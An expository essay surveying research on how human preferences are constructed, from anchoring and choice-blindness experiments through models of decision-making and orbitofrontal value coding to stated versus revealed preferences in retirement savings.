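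The order of the questions had a similar effect in another experiment, with tones ten times as long. Students who priced the shortest tone first asked an average of $5.56 to listen to five minutes of noise. Those who priced the longest tone first asked only $5.16 for ten minutes. Each group's prices rose with the length of the tone, so either set of prices would have looked sensible on its own.

Ariely and colleagues tested whether people were only taking the suggested amount as a hint about how bad the tone was. They gave 44 students three different sounds, with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order or in reverse. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts, so the order shouldn't have mattered if the amounts were only hints. But students who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who started at 90 asked for 63.

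These experiments come close to testing whether people discover a preference or construct one, because participants started from different prices and then gained experience. In one version, they competed in auctions where the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Bids within each auction group converged, but groups that had started with a suggested price of 10 cents bid an average of 38 cents for the 30-second tone, while groups that had started with a dollar bid $1.32. So when traders come to agree on a price, they haven't necessarily discovered what the good is worth to them.

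Ariely and colleagues point out that a buyer who remembers her earlier choices and keeps her later ones consistent with them will never violate transitivity. Her purchases can satisfy the axioms of revealed preference even though her first choice was arbitrary.

However, only a fairly narrow part of the students' preferences was arbitrary. When they ranked the tone among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the suggested payment made no detectable difference. It apparently changed how much money they would trade for the noise, but not how much they disliked it. The effect doesn't depend on money, since people's trade-offs between the tone and a drink of vinegar and Gatorade shifted too. To avoid the drink, those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it on average, compared with 162 seconds for those first asked about three minutes.

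Participants did all the pricing within single sessions, most of which lasted about 25 minutes. The experiments show that an arbitrary answer can shape the next few answers, but they don't show whether the effect would last a week.

### Weaker effects in replications

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the anchoring manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects with common market goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failure to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in the Data Colada post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that these results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Both sides could have a point, because an estimate can be too imprecise to rule out either the original effect or no effect.

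Pooling many experiments helps with this problem. *Anchoring in economics*, by Maniadis and co-authors, combines 53 studies of how a suggested number (an *anchor*) affects what people will pay or accept. It finds a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price, smaller than early studies had reported. The correlations for Ariely and colleagues' six products ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, also a meta-analysis, reports an effect that remains large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But it reports reduced or null effects for random anchors and for participants with incentives to answer well. Maniadis and his co-authors also found smaller effects for random anchors, but no discernible difference from financial incentives.

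Random anchors matter most to the argument about preferences. A buyer who sees a price of $70 may reasonably take it as a sign of quality, so an effect of realistic prices doesn't show that her valuation is arbitrary. An effect of her social security number is much harder to justify. Random digits probably don't triple what people will pay in general, but even a small effect of an irrelevant number needs some explanation. It is plausible that many buyers have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure.

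### Defending a choice one didn't make

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People failed to notice most of the swaps, and many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*, and they later found it among supermarket shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea.

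These people may have slightly preferred one face and then forgotten what it looked like, so the swaps don't show that they had no preference. But the swaps do undermine people's explanations as evidence. If someone can explain a choice she never made as fluently as one she did make, we can learn little from her explanation about why she chose as she did.

In a later experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose again between the same faces. People who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected. Thomas Strandberg, working with Johansson and Hall, altered people's answers to a questionnaire about their political opinions and asked them to explain the altered answers. The participants' opinions moved towards the false answers, and some of the change remained a week later. Apparently, people can come to hold a preference partly because they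 falsely believe they already hold it.

### Does choosing change what people like?

Psychologists had suspected since the 1950s that even ordinary choices change people's preferences. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate household goods, choose one of two as a gift, and then rate the goods again. The chosen item's rating usually went up and the rejected one's went down. Many psychologists concluded that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

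In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose that each person likes one of two posters at 7 and the other at 5, and that every rating is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low. A quarter of people will then rate both posters at 6. Experimenters select these people because they seem indifferent, and each then chooses the poster she likes better. On the second rating, the errors average out, so the chosen poster gets 7 on average and the rejected one gets 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 only because the choice showed which poster each person already preferred, which the first ratings did not.

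To correct for this, Chen and Risen proposed a comparison group that rates everything twice before choosing. In the example, this group would also show a gap of 2, though its choices came too late to cause it. Only a larger gap in the group that chose between the ratings would be evidence that choosing changed preferences. When Chen and Risen tested such a comparison group, its ratings moved apart too, which means that much of the older evidence can't establish that choosing changes preferences.

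Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided the problem by making the choice uninformative. They told people they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense. These choices couldn't reveal any preference between the destinations, yet people later gave higher ratings to the ones they thought they had chosen. This didn't happen when a computer chose for them. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the studies free of Chen and Risen's artefact and found that choosing still changed preferences. Studies that swap photographs also avoid the problem, because the swap pushes people away from whatever preference their original choice revealed.

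A choice can create part of the preference it seems to express. Sharot and colleagues found that the resulting changes in preference can last for years, at least for people who made the choice themselves.

### Preferences that fade within minutes

Other constructed preferences last only as long as people need them to make a decision. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008), students rated features of jobs, such as a private office or a 35-minute commute, from −5 to +5, then chose between two imaginary offers. One paid $800 more than the industry average and included generous holidays, but came with a cubicle and a long commute. The other paid $600 less than average and included little holiday, but came with a private office and a short commute.

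By the time students had chosen between two jobs, their ratings of the jobs' features had shifted to support their choice. Those who took the better-paid job rated the salary higher than before and the private office they were giving up lower. A week later, the ratings of 28 students no longer differed significantly from their starting ratings.

In a second experiment, with 82 students, the average advantage of the chosen offer in a new pair of jobs rose from 0.84 before the choice to 1.56 just after it, then fell to 1.01 ten minutes later. Ratings for the original pair returned to their starting level within about 15 minutes among students who took the private office, but not among those who took the higher salary. Simon and colleagues had no clear explanation for the exception.

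They think these shifts help people choose between nearly equal options. The shifts strengthened the preference students already leaned towards. If this effect were permanent, every close decision would distort later ones. The effect's disappearance may also explain why a new coat seems less attractive at home than it did in the shop.

People kept their arbitrary prices for the sounds for a whole session, but the jobs' added appeal faded sooner. The difference may be due to what people had to do next. Ariely and colleagues' participants kept answering the same kind of question and could carry their last price forward. Simon and colleagues told their students that the companies had moved out of state, so the students had no reason to think about the offers again. Simon and colleagues also note that nothing real was at stake for their participants. They expect changes to last longer when a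 decision involves unfamiliar features or when people keep returning to it. For example, a driver who regrets buying her car may think about that decision every time she buys petrol.

### What people learn from repeated choices

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how experience turns a tentative preference into a settled one. In their example, a man buying his first baby stroller doesn't know whether a heavy one will be more stable or just harder to push. A parent who has owned a heavy stroller knows that she wants a light one and how much she would give up to get it.

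In one experiment, 84 students judged unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the points students earned for listening. Some students first read descriptions, some listened to the sounds, some made easy choices in which one sound was plainly better, and some made hard choices, such as between a quieter sound and one that earned more points. All the students then made 45 choices between new sounds and divided 100 points among the sounds to show how much they liked each.

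Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice conflicted with these final ratings. Among students who had only listened at first, the conflict rate fell from 35 per cent in the first nine choices to 21 per cent in the last nine. It fell significantly in every group except the one that had begun with hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely infer that hard choices had already stabilised those students' preferences. However, the groups' total numbers of conflicts didn't differ significantly, which weakens the evidence for this inference.

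The students' confidence was a poor guide to their consistency. Those who began with easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who began with hard ones, even though the easy choices gave them no practice in making trade-offs. In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) argue that the feeling of having a preference doesn't merely reflect how strong an underlying preference is or how easily it comes to mind. A person can feel that she has a preference, or should be able to form one, before she has evaluated the options. Ana's certainty that she prefers soup is therefore limited evidence that she will say the same tomorrow.

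In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 39 students chose a microwave oven twelve times, each time from a set of three. They became faster, and the share of choices that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 60 per cent in the first half to 49 per cent in the second. Random choices would conflict with the ratings about 67 per cent of the time, so the early choices were barely better than random. The share could also have fallen if the students' preferences drifted at a steady rate and never settled, because the later choices were made closer in time to the final ratings and so would match them better. Only another round of ratings on a later day could rule this out.

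People who choose consistently may have learned which option to choose in a particular setting without learning how to trade one attribute against another (Amir and Levav, 2008). Suppose that Ana's canteen offers soup, a large salad and a smaller salad at the same price as the large one. The small salad is a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than the other. It makes the large salad look like a bargain, so Ana takes that every day. Her preference for salad would look stable to an observer, even though she has never had to decide how much a hot meal is worth to her. When the canteen stops offering the small salad, she has to work out again which meal she prefers.

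In Amir and Levav's experiments, people who practised choosing with a decoy became consistent while the decoy was there. But their preferences held up less well in a new setting than those of people who had practised on the trade-off itself. This is a reason to retest people with different menus as well as on different days.

### Preferences waiting to be found

Itamar Simonson, who has done extensive research on constructed preferences, argued in 2008 that his field had drawn overly broad conclusions. He thought much of the evidence reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is at hand. This doesn't show that they have no preferences apart from the comparison. He proposed that people also have *inherent* preferences, which context doesn't determine. A person may be receptive or unreceptive to a kind of product before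 she encounters it, and even before it exists. Such preferences should matter most when people experience a product and can no longer see the alternatives. For example, Ana may pick the medium mattress in a shop because it stands between a soft one and a firm one, then find on the first night that it is too hard for her.

The experiments with sounds are mixed evidence for Simonson's view. Even after participants had experienced the sound, an irrelevant number influenced the price they put on it. But the number didn't detectably change how annoying they found the sound compared with other things. People may have inherent likes and dislikes without having an inherent sense of what they are worth in money.

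Simonson's critics doubted that the idea of inherent preferences was clear enough. *Preference construction and preference stability* points out that construction can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If so, Ana's bad night may reflect her expectations in the shop as well as what she liked all along. *The Synthesis of Preference* likens inherent preferences to the economist's idea of a master list of utilities, which researchers studying construction had set out to replace.

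The comparison with a master list may be unfair, because being receptive to something takes much less than having a ranking of everything. Ana could be disposed to enjoy both a soup and a salad that she has never tasted, but not yet be disposed to prefer one to the other. Such dispositions can also change. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that most people find their first beer foul, and that many who start with light, sweet beers come to prefer bitter ones. A drinker who now loves bitter beer may always have been capable of learning to like it, but it would be odd to say that she already preferred it when she found it foul.

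### Measuring risk preference twice

For most of the preferences in these experiments, nobody has followed the same people for long. Risk preference, a person's readiness to take chances, is an exception. Researchers usually measure its stability with a *retest correlation*, which compares people's scores on two occasions. It is 1 if the second scores match the first perfectly, allowing for a change of scale, and about 0 if the first scores don't help to predict the second. It doesn't detect a change that everyone shares, so if a financial crisis made everyone more cautious by the same amount, it would still be 1.

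In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave a large group of adults dozens of measures of risk-taking and retested some of the participants six months later. Some measures were questionnaires about how willing people are to take risks, some were reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking, and some were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between gambles for real money. The questionnaire results were quite stable, while the task results were generally much less stable. Frey and colleagues also used people's reports to extract a general factor of risk preference, rather like a measure of general intelligence. This factor was highly stable over the six months.

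The questionnaires and the tasks agreed only weakly. A person who described herself as a risk-taker was not much more likely than anyone else to choose the risky gambles. In 2025, a much larger meta-analysis by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues also found that self-reports were more stable than behavioural measures, though this varied with age and the kind of risk, and that agreement between measures was low.

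Unreliable tasks account for some of the disagreement, because noise in a measure lowers its correlation with other measures. If errors on the two measures are unrelated, the highest correlation we can expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a task has a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire 0.8, that limit is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. Noise at this level wouldn't remove the correlation between two measures of the same preference, so correlations near zero suggest that the tasks are either far noisier than this or measure something else.

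The stability of questionnaire answers also has more than one explanation. A person asked how willing she is to take risks can draw on years of experience, so her answer averages over many occasions, whereas a task records a few choices between unfamiliar gambles. But she may also give the same answer twice because she consistently sees herself as bold, whether or not she is. The link between questionnaire answers and risky activities such as smoking is some evidence that people see themselves accurately, although they reported those activities themselves.

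## How the mind and brain produce a choice

The gambling tasks whose results matched people's descriptions of themselves so poorly may partly measure how people cope with complicated offers. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea compared lotteries with riskless payments designed to look like them. For example, suppose ten of 100 boxes hold $25 each and the rest are empty. The lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random. Its *deterministic mirror* pays one hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain.

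People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and economists usually treat this as part of a person's preferences about risk. Oprea found the same pattern, often equally strong, in how people valued the mirrors, which involve no chance. People who showed the pattern more strongly with mirrors also tended to do so with lotteries. He concluded that much of what looks like a risk preference comes from mistakes in handling complexity.

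Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in a comment that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors. They found that participants who answered the comprehension questions correctly no longer valued mirrors and lotteries alike, and that the familiar pattern appeared in how they valued lotteries, not mirrors. Confusion about the mirrors can't explain the pattern in this group, though they may still have found lotteries harder to value. For the other participants, it is hard to tell whether a price reflects an attitude to risk or confusion.

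The dispute is about how people arrive at their valuations, and we can't infer that from the valuations alone. We also can't infer from a preference ordering how someone arrived at it. Someone who consults a standing value for each dish and someone who compares the dishes afresh every day could choose the same lunches for a month.

### Evidence that builds up to a choice

The best-known model with stored values is the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists first developed for memory and perception. Suppose curry is worth 3 units to Ana, soup 2 and salad 1. When she chooses between two dishes A and B, the model assumes that she keeps a running total of evidence, x, which starts at 0. At each moment she adds a noisy sample of the difference between the two values. If the total reaches an upper bound b, she takes A, and if it falls to −b, she takes B. In symbols,

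dx = k(v_A − v_B) dt + σ dW,

where v_A and v_B are the values, k is the speed at which a difference in value turns into evidence, dW is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The probability that she takes A is then

1 / (1 + exp(−2kb(v_A − v_B)/σ²)).

If we set k, b and σ to 1, the model predicts the following:

| Choice | Difference in value | Takes the better dish | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
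| Curry or soup | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Soup or salad | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Curry or salad | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

Close decisions are slower and less consistent, as they usually are in experiments. The last row can be calculated from the other two. Ana chooses curry over soup at odds of about 7.4 to 1, and soup over salad at the same odds. Multiplying these gives odds of about 55 to 1 for curry over salad, or 98 per cent. The odds can be multiplied because both of the first two comparisons use the same value for soup. If she had a separate tendency for each pair, the first two percentages would not determine the third.

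The basic model leaves out where people look. Vaidya and Fellows (2015), in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, note that people more often choose the option they look at longer, even if they rated it lower beforehand. They tested 33 people with frontal-lobe damage and 27 healthy people, and found that damage to the upper middle part of the prefrontal cortex strengthened this bias. So a choice can depend on how the options are laid out as well as on the standing value a person gives them.

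The model also holds values fixed and attributes inconsistent choices to noise. Ariel Zylberberg and colleagues questioned this in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024). They analysed choices between snacks that people had already valued. Their algorithm raises a snack's value slightly whenever the person picks it and lowers it whenever she rejects it. The updated values predicted choices and response times better than the stated values did. They also better explained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. Some of the improvement may come from correcting errors in the stated values.

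Zylberberg and colleagues explain the rest by assuming that each sample of evidence resembles the one just before it. If Ana happens to be thinking about how warming soup is, she is more likely to choose it, and she may still be thinking about that when she next chooses. Part of what the standard model treats as noise would then be a real, temporary change in how much she values soup.

### Samples and questions to memory

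Other models don't need a stored value for each option. In *decision by sampling*, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, a person compares an amount with a few others that she remembers or can see, and counts how many it exceeds. Suppose a curry costs £7 and Ana remembers lunch prices of £4, £5, £6 and £9. The curry costs more than three of the four, so it seems expensive. After a week in a city where lunch cost £6, £9, £11 and £12, the curry costs more than only one of the prices she remembers, so it seems cheap. Her taste for curry hasn't changed, and she never had a stored value for losing £7.

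This model also explains why an extra £5 matters less to someone already getting £100. People come across small sums more often than large ones, so a rise from £5 to £10 passes more of the sums they remember than a rise from £105 to £110. Ana needs only to tell which of two amounts is larger and to prefer paying less, but her ranking of whole meals can change with the prices she happens to remember.

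*Query theory* concerns reasons rather than amounts. It assumes that people decide what they prefer by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why take the money now?" and "Why wait?", and recalling reasons in answer to each. The first question brings up the most reasons, because recalling them makes the reasons on the other side harder to recall. The wording of the choice determines which question comes first.

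Elke Weber, Eric Johnson and colleagues tested in 2007 whether the order of people's thoughts affects their choices between a smaller gift certificate soon and a larger one later. People are usually more impatient when they consider delaying a reward than when they consider bringing one forward. Those facing a delay tended to think first of reasons to have the certificate now. When the experimenters told people to list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference in impatience disappeared. This is good evidence that the order affects the choice, because the experimenters changed it themselves. People might still combine their reasons into a value for each option and compare those values, but the values would exist only once they had thought of the reasons.

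### Ratings that shift before the decision

In these two models, what a person remembers affects her choice. In *constraint satisfaction*, the emerging choice also affects her opinion of the options' features. In a network model of the two job offers described earlier, each job and each feature is a unit with a level of activation. A job and its attractive features raise each other's activation, while the two jobs lower each other's. If the job with the private office gains a small lead, it makes the office seem more attractive, which increases the lead. The network settles when one job is well ahead and the features' activations largely support it.

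Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak, in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction* (2004), first tested whether one strong consideration could change people's opinions of unrelated features. They gave 80 students two job offers, with one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When the job with the private office had the good location, 92 per cent took it. When it had the bad location, only 28 per cent did. A lively neighbourhood doesn't make a private office more useful. But after the decision, students who took one job differed reliably from those who took the other in how important they thought the office and the commute were, though they hadn't differed before it.

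To find out whether ratings shift before people commit themselves, Simon and colleagues removed the locations and told another 80 students to hold off deciding, because a corporation might buy one of the companies. The students rated the features again while they waited, and only then said which way they were leaning. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 to 1, on which negative numbers favour the better-paid job:

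| Final choice | Before seeing the offers | While waiting | After deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-paid job | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 |
| Job with private office | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Those who chose the better-paid job showed a reliable shift while waiting, but the changes in the other group were too small to be significant.

Another reason for caution is that all but four of the 80 students kept to their first leaning, so many may have privately made up their minds before they gave the second ratings. The wording also changed between ratings. Students first rated a cubicle in general, then the cubicle at a named company, whose higher salary may have made it easier to accept. But everyone saw the same new wording, so it can't easily explain why the two groups in the first experiment moved in opposite directions.

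Constraint satisfaction starts from preferences that people already have. In their later work on how these shifts fade, Simon and colleagues suggest that a decision temporarily changes the activation of the units but not the more lasting links between them. The shifts also only strengthened existing leanings. Standing preferences about offices and salaries could therefore help determine the choice, even though the large gap between the jobs lasts only as long as the decision.

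### Cells that track the value of juice

Neuroscientists have looked for values directly in the brain. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple chooses each equally often, one drop of grape is worth three of apple to it. The researchers can then check whether a cell's activity follows these relative values.

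The laboratory's page at Washington University in St. Louis describes three groups of cells. Some track the value of one particular juice on offer, some track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, and some track which juice it chooses. The first group, called *offer value* cells, are the candidate inputs to a decision. In monkeys, each of these cells tracks the same juice wherever it appears. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found similar groups in mice, except that the mouse cells represent options by position.

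An ordering also requires that a juice keep its value when the alternative changes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, reported that some cells meet this condition. In a restaurant example from Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), such a cell would respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster. Choices that depend only on fixed values like these can't form a cycle, apart from random errors.

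The cells adjust to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell can add up to 20 spikes a second. If offers run from 0 to 4 units of value, each unit adds 5 spikes, but if they run from 0 to 10, each unit adds only 2. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, this adjustment would bias choices if the rest of the circuit didn't correct for it. But changing the range didn't change the monkeys' preferences, so the circuit apparently does correct for it.

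All this evidence is correlational. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested for a causal effect by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose. Cells for the two juices lie mixed together, so a weak current should add spikes for both, but the extra spikes should add more value to the juice with the wider range. With the numbers above, 2 extra spikes add a whole unit to a juice whose offers run up to 10, and only 0.4 to one whose offers run up to 4. The current should therefore push choices towards the juice with the wider range. It did, and the effect was larger when the ranges differed more. A stronger current made the monkeys' choices more erratic. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa later found that stimulation could also disrupt the comparison between offers without altering their values (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying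 economic choices*, 2022).

The best evidence that values are inputs to a choice comes from monkeys choosing repeatedly between two familiar juices. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that he thinks the same circuit underlies choices between "different dishes on a restaurant menu, financial investments, or candidates in an election", which goes well beyond what those experiments tested.

Padoa-Schioppa holds that the brain computes values when the options appear, so a value in the brain need not be a stored one. Values also change with the animal's state. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes orbitofrontal cells that respond to an odour associated with a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

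### Damage to the frontal lobe

If values in this part of the brain guide choices, damage to it should make choices less consistent. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) found in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* that people with such damage violated GARP, the consistency test for purchases, much more often than others did.

But people can violate a consistency test more often without losing their ordering. Suppose Ana ranks curry above soup and soup above salad, and picks the dish she prefers from each pair with probability p. Her three picks form a cycle if she errs only between curry and salad, or if she errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The probability of a cycle is therefore

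p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The chance of a cycle is about 5 per cent at p = 0.95 and 16 per cent at p = 0.8. Cycles are about three times as common at the lower value because her choices vary more, though her ranking is the same.

In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had people choose repeatedly between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles. People with ventromedial frontal damage chose more variably than those without it, but their choices were still consistent with transitive preferences. The region seems to help people make the same choice each time, but they can have a preference ordering without it.

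Brain damage may even weaken some biases. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was likelier to win, then bet on the outcome. Healthy people's previous bets influenced their next ones, and biases of this kind were weaker in people with the damage.

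Experiments that silence the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have produced conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that inactivating the medial part in rats didn't affect their choices, as they had earlier found for the lateral part. The same procedure disrupted another task, so the inactivation was working. Kuwabara and colleagues, however, found that silencing the lateral part in mice made their choices erratic, and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper brain structure, for economic decisions. The animals' experience may explain some of these differences. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex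 to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose values they have directly experienced.

### Choosing without a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain routinely computes values, meaning numbers on a single scale that covers every kind of good. They accept that people can work out such values when they have to, but think most choices don't require it. Someone who is very thirsty will take an orange over a car without putting a number on either. A person looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider the area only if the rents are similar. In experiments where people choose what information to uncover, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute at a time, which would be an odd way to calculate a total for each option.

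Hayden and Niv also doubt that the recorded signals are values. A good option attracts attention and prompts more vigorous action, so a cell that tracks either will appear to track value. Or a cell might just identify the juice. If it responds differently to each of three juices for reasons unrelated to value, there is still a one in three chance that its responses will rise or fall in line with the monkey's ranking. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If a cell encodes value, two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.2 millilitres.

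They suggest that animals instead learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that strengthens whichever action turns out better than expected may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions, so it has learned what it needs for this menu, but it has no ordering of the other three actions. Its strengths don't reflect that 2 drops are better than 1, or that the last two actions are equally good.

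An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues fits this idea. People learned to choose between two options that sometimes won money, and between two others that sometimes lost it. When the researchers then mixed the pairs, people tended to choose the better option from the losing pair over the worse option from the winning pair, apparently because it had been the favourite in its own pair. This could also happen if people learn an option's value relative to the others available. Either way, what they learned misleads them when the options change.

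The monkey experiments answer some of Hayden and Niv's objections. Cells that only identified a juice wouldn't respond more to larger amounts of it. An increase in attention wouldn't obviously favour the juice with the wider range, as the electric current did. Hayden and Niv also cite a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which cells responded weakly to a reward paired with a better one and strongly to the same reward paired with a worse one. They interpret these responses as signalling which reward the monkey preferred. But Tremblay and Schultz presented the pairs in separate blocks of trials, so the cells had time to adjust to each range. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs and found stable responses.

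A harder objection from Hayden and Niv is that we infer an animal's values from its choices, so anything that affects those choices will correlate with the inferred values. To show that a cell encodes value rather than preference, we would need cases where the two differ, but we have no separate measure of value to identify them. This matters less if we only want to know about a preference ordering, which only has to rank the options. They note, though, that even a ranking should be transitive and stay the same when the alternatives change.

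### Two options or a whole ranking

Orderly choices alone don't show that the chooser has a ranking. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm with 302 neurons passes the GARP test, choosing "as if maximizing economic utility". A process can also compare options without containing a ranking of them. Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of honeybees picks a new home. Potential sites differ in about 20 attributes, and each scout makes a rough check of three or four attributes before advertising a site to other bees. Sites that attract more scouts gain still more, until one wins. The swarm's choice depends on the quality of the sites, although no bee has ranked them.

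To find out whether an ordering causes Ana's choices, we could change her value for one dish and see how her choices change on every menu that contains it. In the drift-diffusion example, raising the value of salad from 1 to 2 should make her choose it over soup half the time instead of 12 per cent of the time, and over curry 12 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Her choices between curry and soup shouldn't change. If she had only a learned habit for each pair, we could change her choice between salad and soup without changing her choice between salad and curry.

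The monkey studies cover different parts of this test. The stimulation experiment changed values and shifted choices, but it offered only two juices in each session, so its causal evidence is limited to comparisons between two options. The study of changing menus covered more pairs, but the researchers recorded the cells' activity without altering it.

In another test, in 2020, Matthew Gardner, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues gave rats pairs of food pellets that they had eaten before but had never chosen between. Even healthy rats had trouble settling on a preference at first, and silencing the lateral orbitofrontal cortex made this worse. If the rats had already had a single ranking of the pellets, the new pairs should have been no harder than the old ones. The rats seem to have worked out how the two pellets compared only when they had to choose.

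## Stated and revealed preferences compared

Researchers can learn which food pellets a rat prefers only by watching what it eats, but they can also ask people what they prefer. A *stated preference* is one we infer from what someone says, including her answers to questions about hypothetical choices. A *revealed preference* is one we infer from choices that have consequences for her. If Ana says in a survey that she likes salad best and then orders curry, the two conflict, and we have to decide how much to trust each.

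Neither what Ana says nor what she orders is her preference itself, unless we define preference as choice. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes both stated and revealed preferences as unobservable, and distinguishes them only in that revealed preferences concern immediate, actual choices. Ana may say "salad" because her doctor is listening, or because a careless answer has no consequences for her. She may also answer strategically if she thinks the canteen will use the survey to decide what to cook. What she orders can also mislead us. The salad may have run out, she may order curry from habit, or she may wrongly believe that the soup contains nuts.

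### When choices and interests diverge

Until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s, most economists assumed that people's choices reveal complete and consistent preferences, and that these preferences measure their welfare. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that this assumption became hard to defend once experiments showed choices changing with details irrelevant to anyone's welfare. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) try to identify when it fails. They call the preferences that represent a person's actual interests *normative preferences*, and they name five conditions under which choices are likely to depart from them. Most of their examples come from American workplace savings plans.

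Passive choice is one condition under which revealed preferences can violate procedure invariance as badly as prices for gambles do, even when people's own retirement money is at stake. Four companies changed what happened to new employees who did nothing. When employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25 to 43 per cent were members six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86 to 96 per cent were members at that point. Another company told new employees that they had to decide whether to join, and its enrolment rate fell between the rates under the two defaults.

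Complexity also makes choices a less reliable guide to people's interests. Participation in savings plans is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds offered. When two firms let employees join by accepting a single preset contribution rate and investment mix, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although all the old options remained. Many of those who had stayed out apparently had nothing against saving but were avoiding a difficult decision.

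People with little experience of a decision may not have learned what suits them. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Beshears and colleagues infer that the early fees were mostly mistakes. The alternative, that new customers think paying late is worth $30 and later change their minds, is implausible. Workers who save too little for retirement don't get monthly feedback that could teach them to save more.

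Marketing can lead people to make choices that are hard to justify on any view of their interests. Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, offer nearly the same investment, but the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest, and better customer service doesn't explain the difference.

The last condition is a delay between costs and benefits. Suppose a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present, however far off it is. She is considering an investment with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 6 one period later. In advance, she counts the cost as 2 and the benefit as 3, so she plans to invest. When the day comes, she counts the cost as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so she doesn't. Her plans and her actions reveal opposite preferences, and we can't determine from the choices alone which one to respect.

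At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they saved too little. A third of these said they would raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues don't take such answers at face value, but they think a good theory should explain both what people say and what they do. They add that researchers can ask people what they want when there is no choice to observe. A diner can say four hours before dinner how many courses she plans to eat, while her choices in the restaurant show only what she wants once the dessert tray is in front of her.

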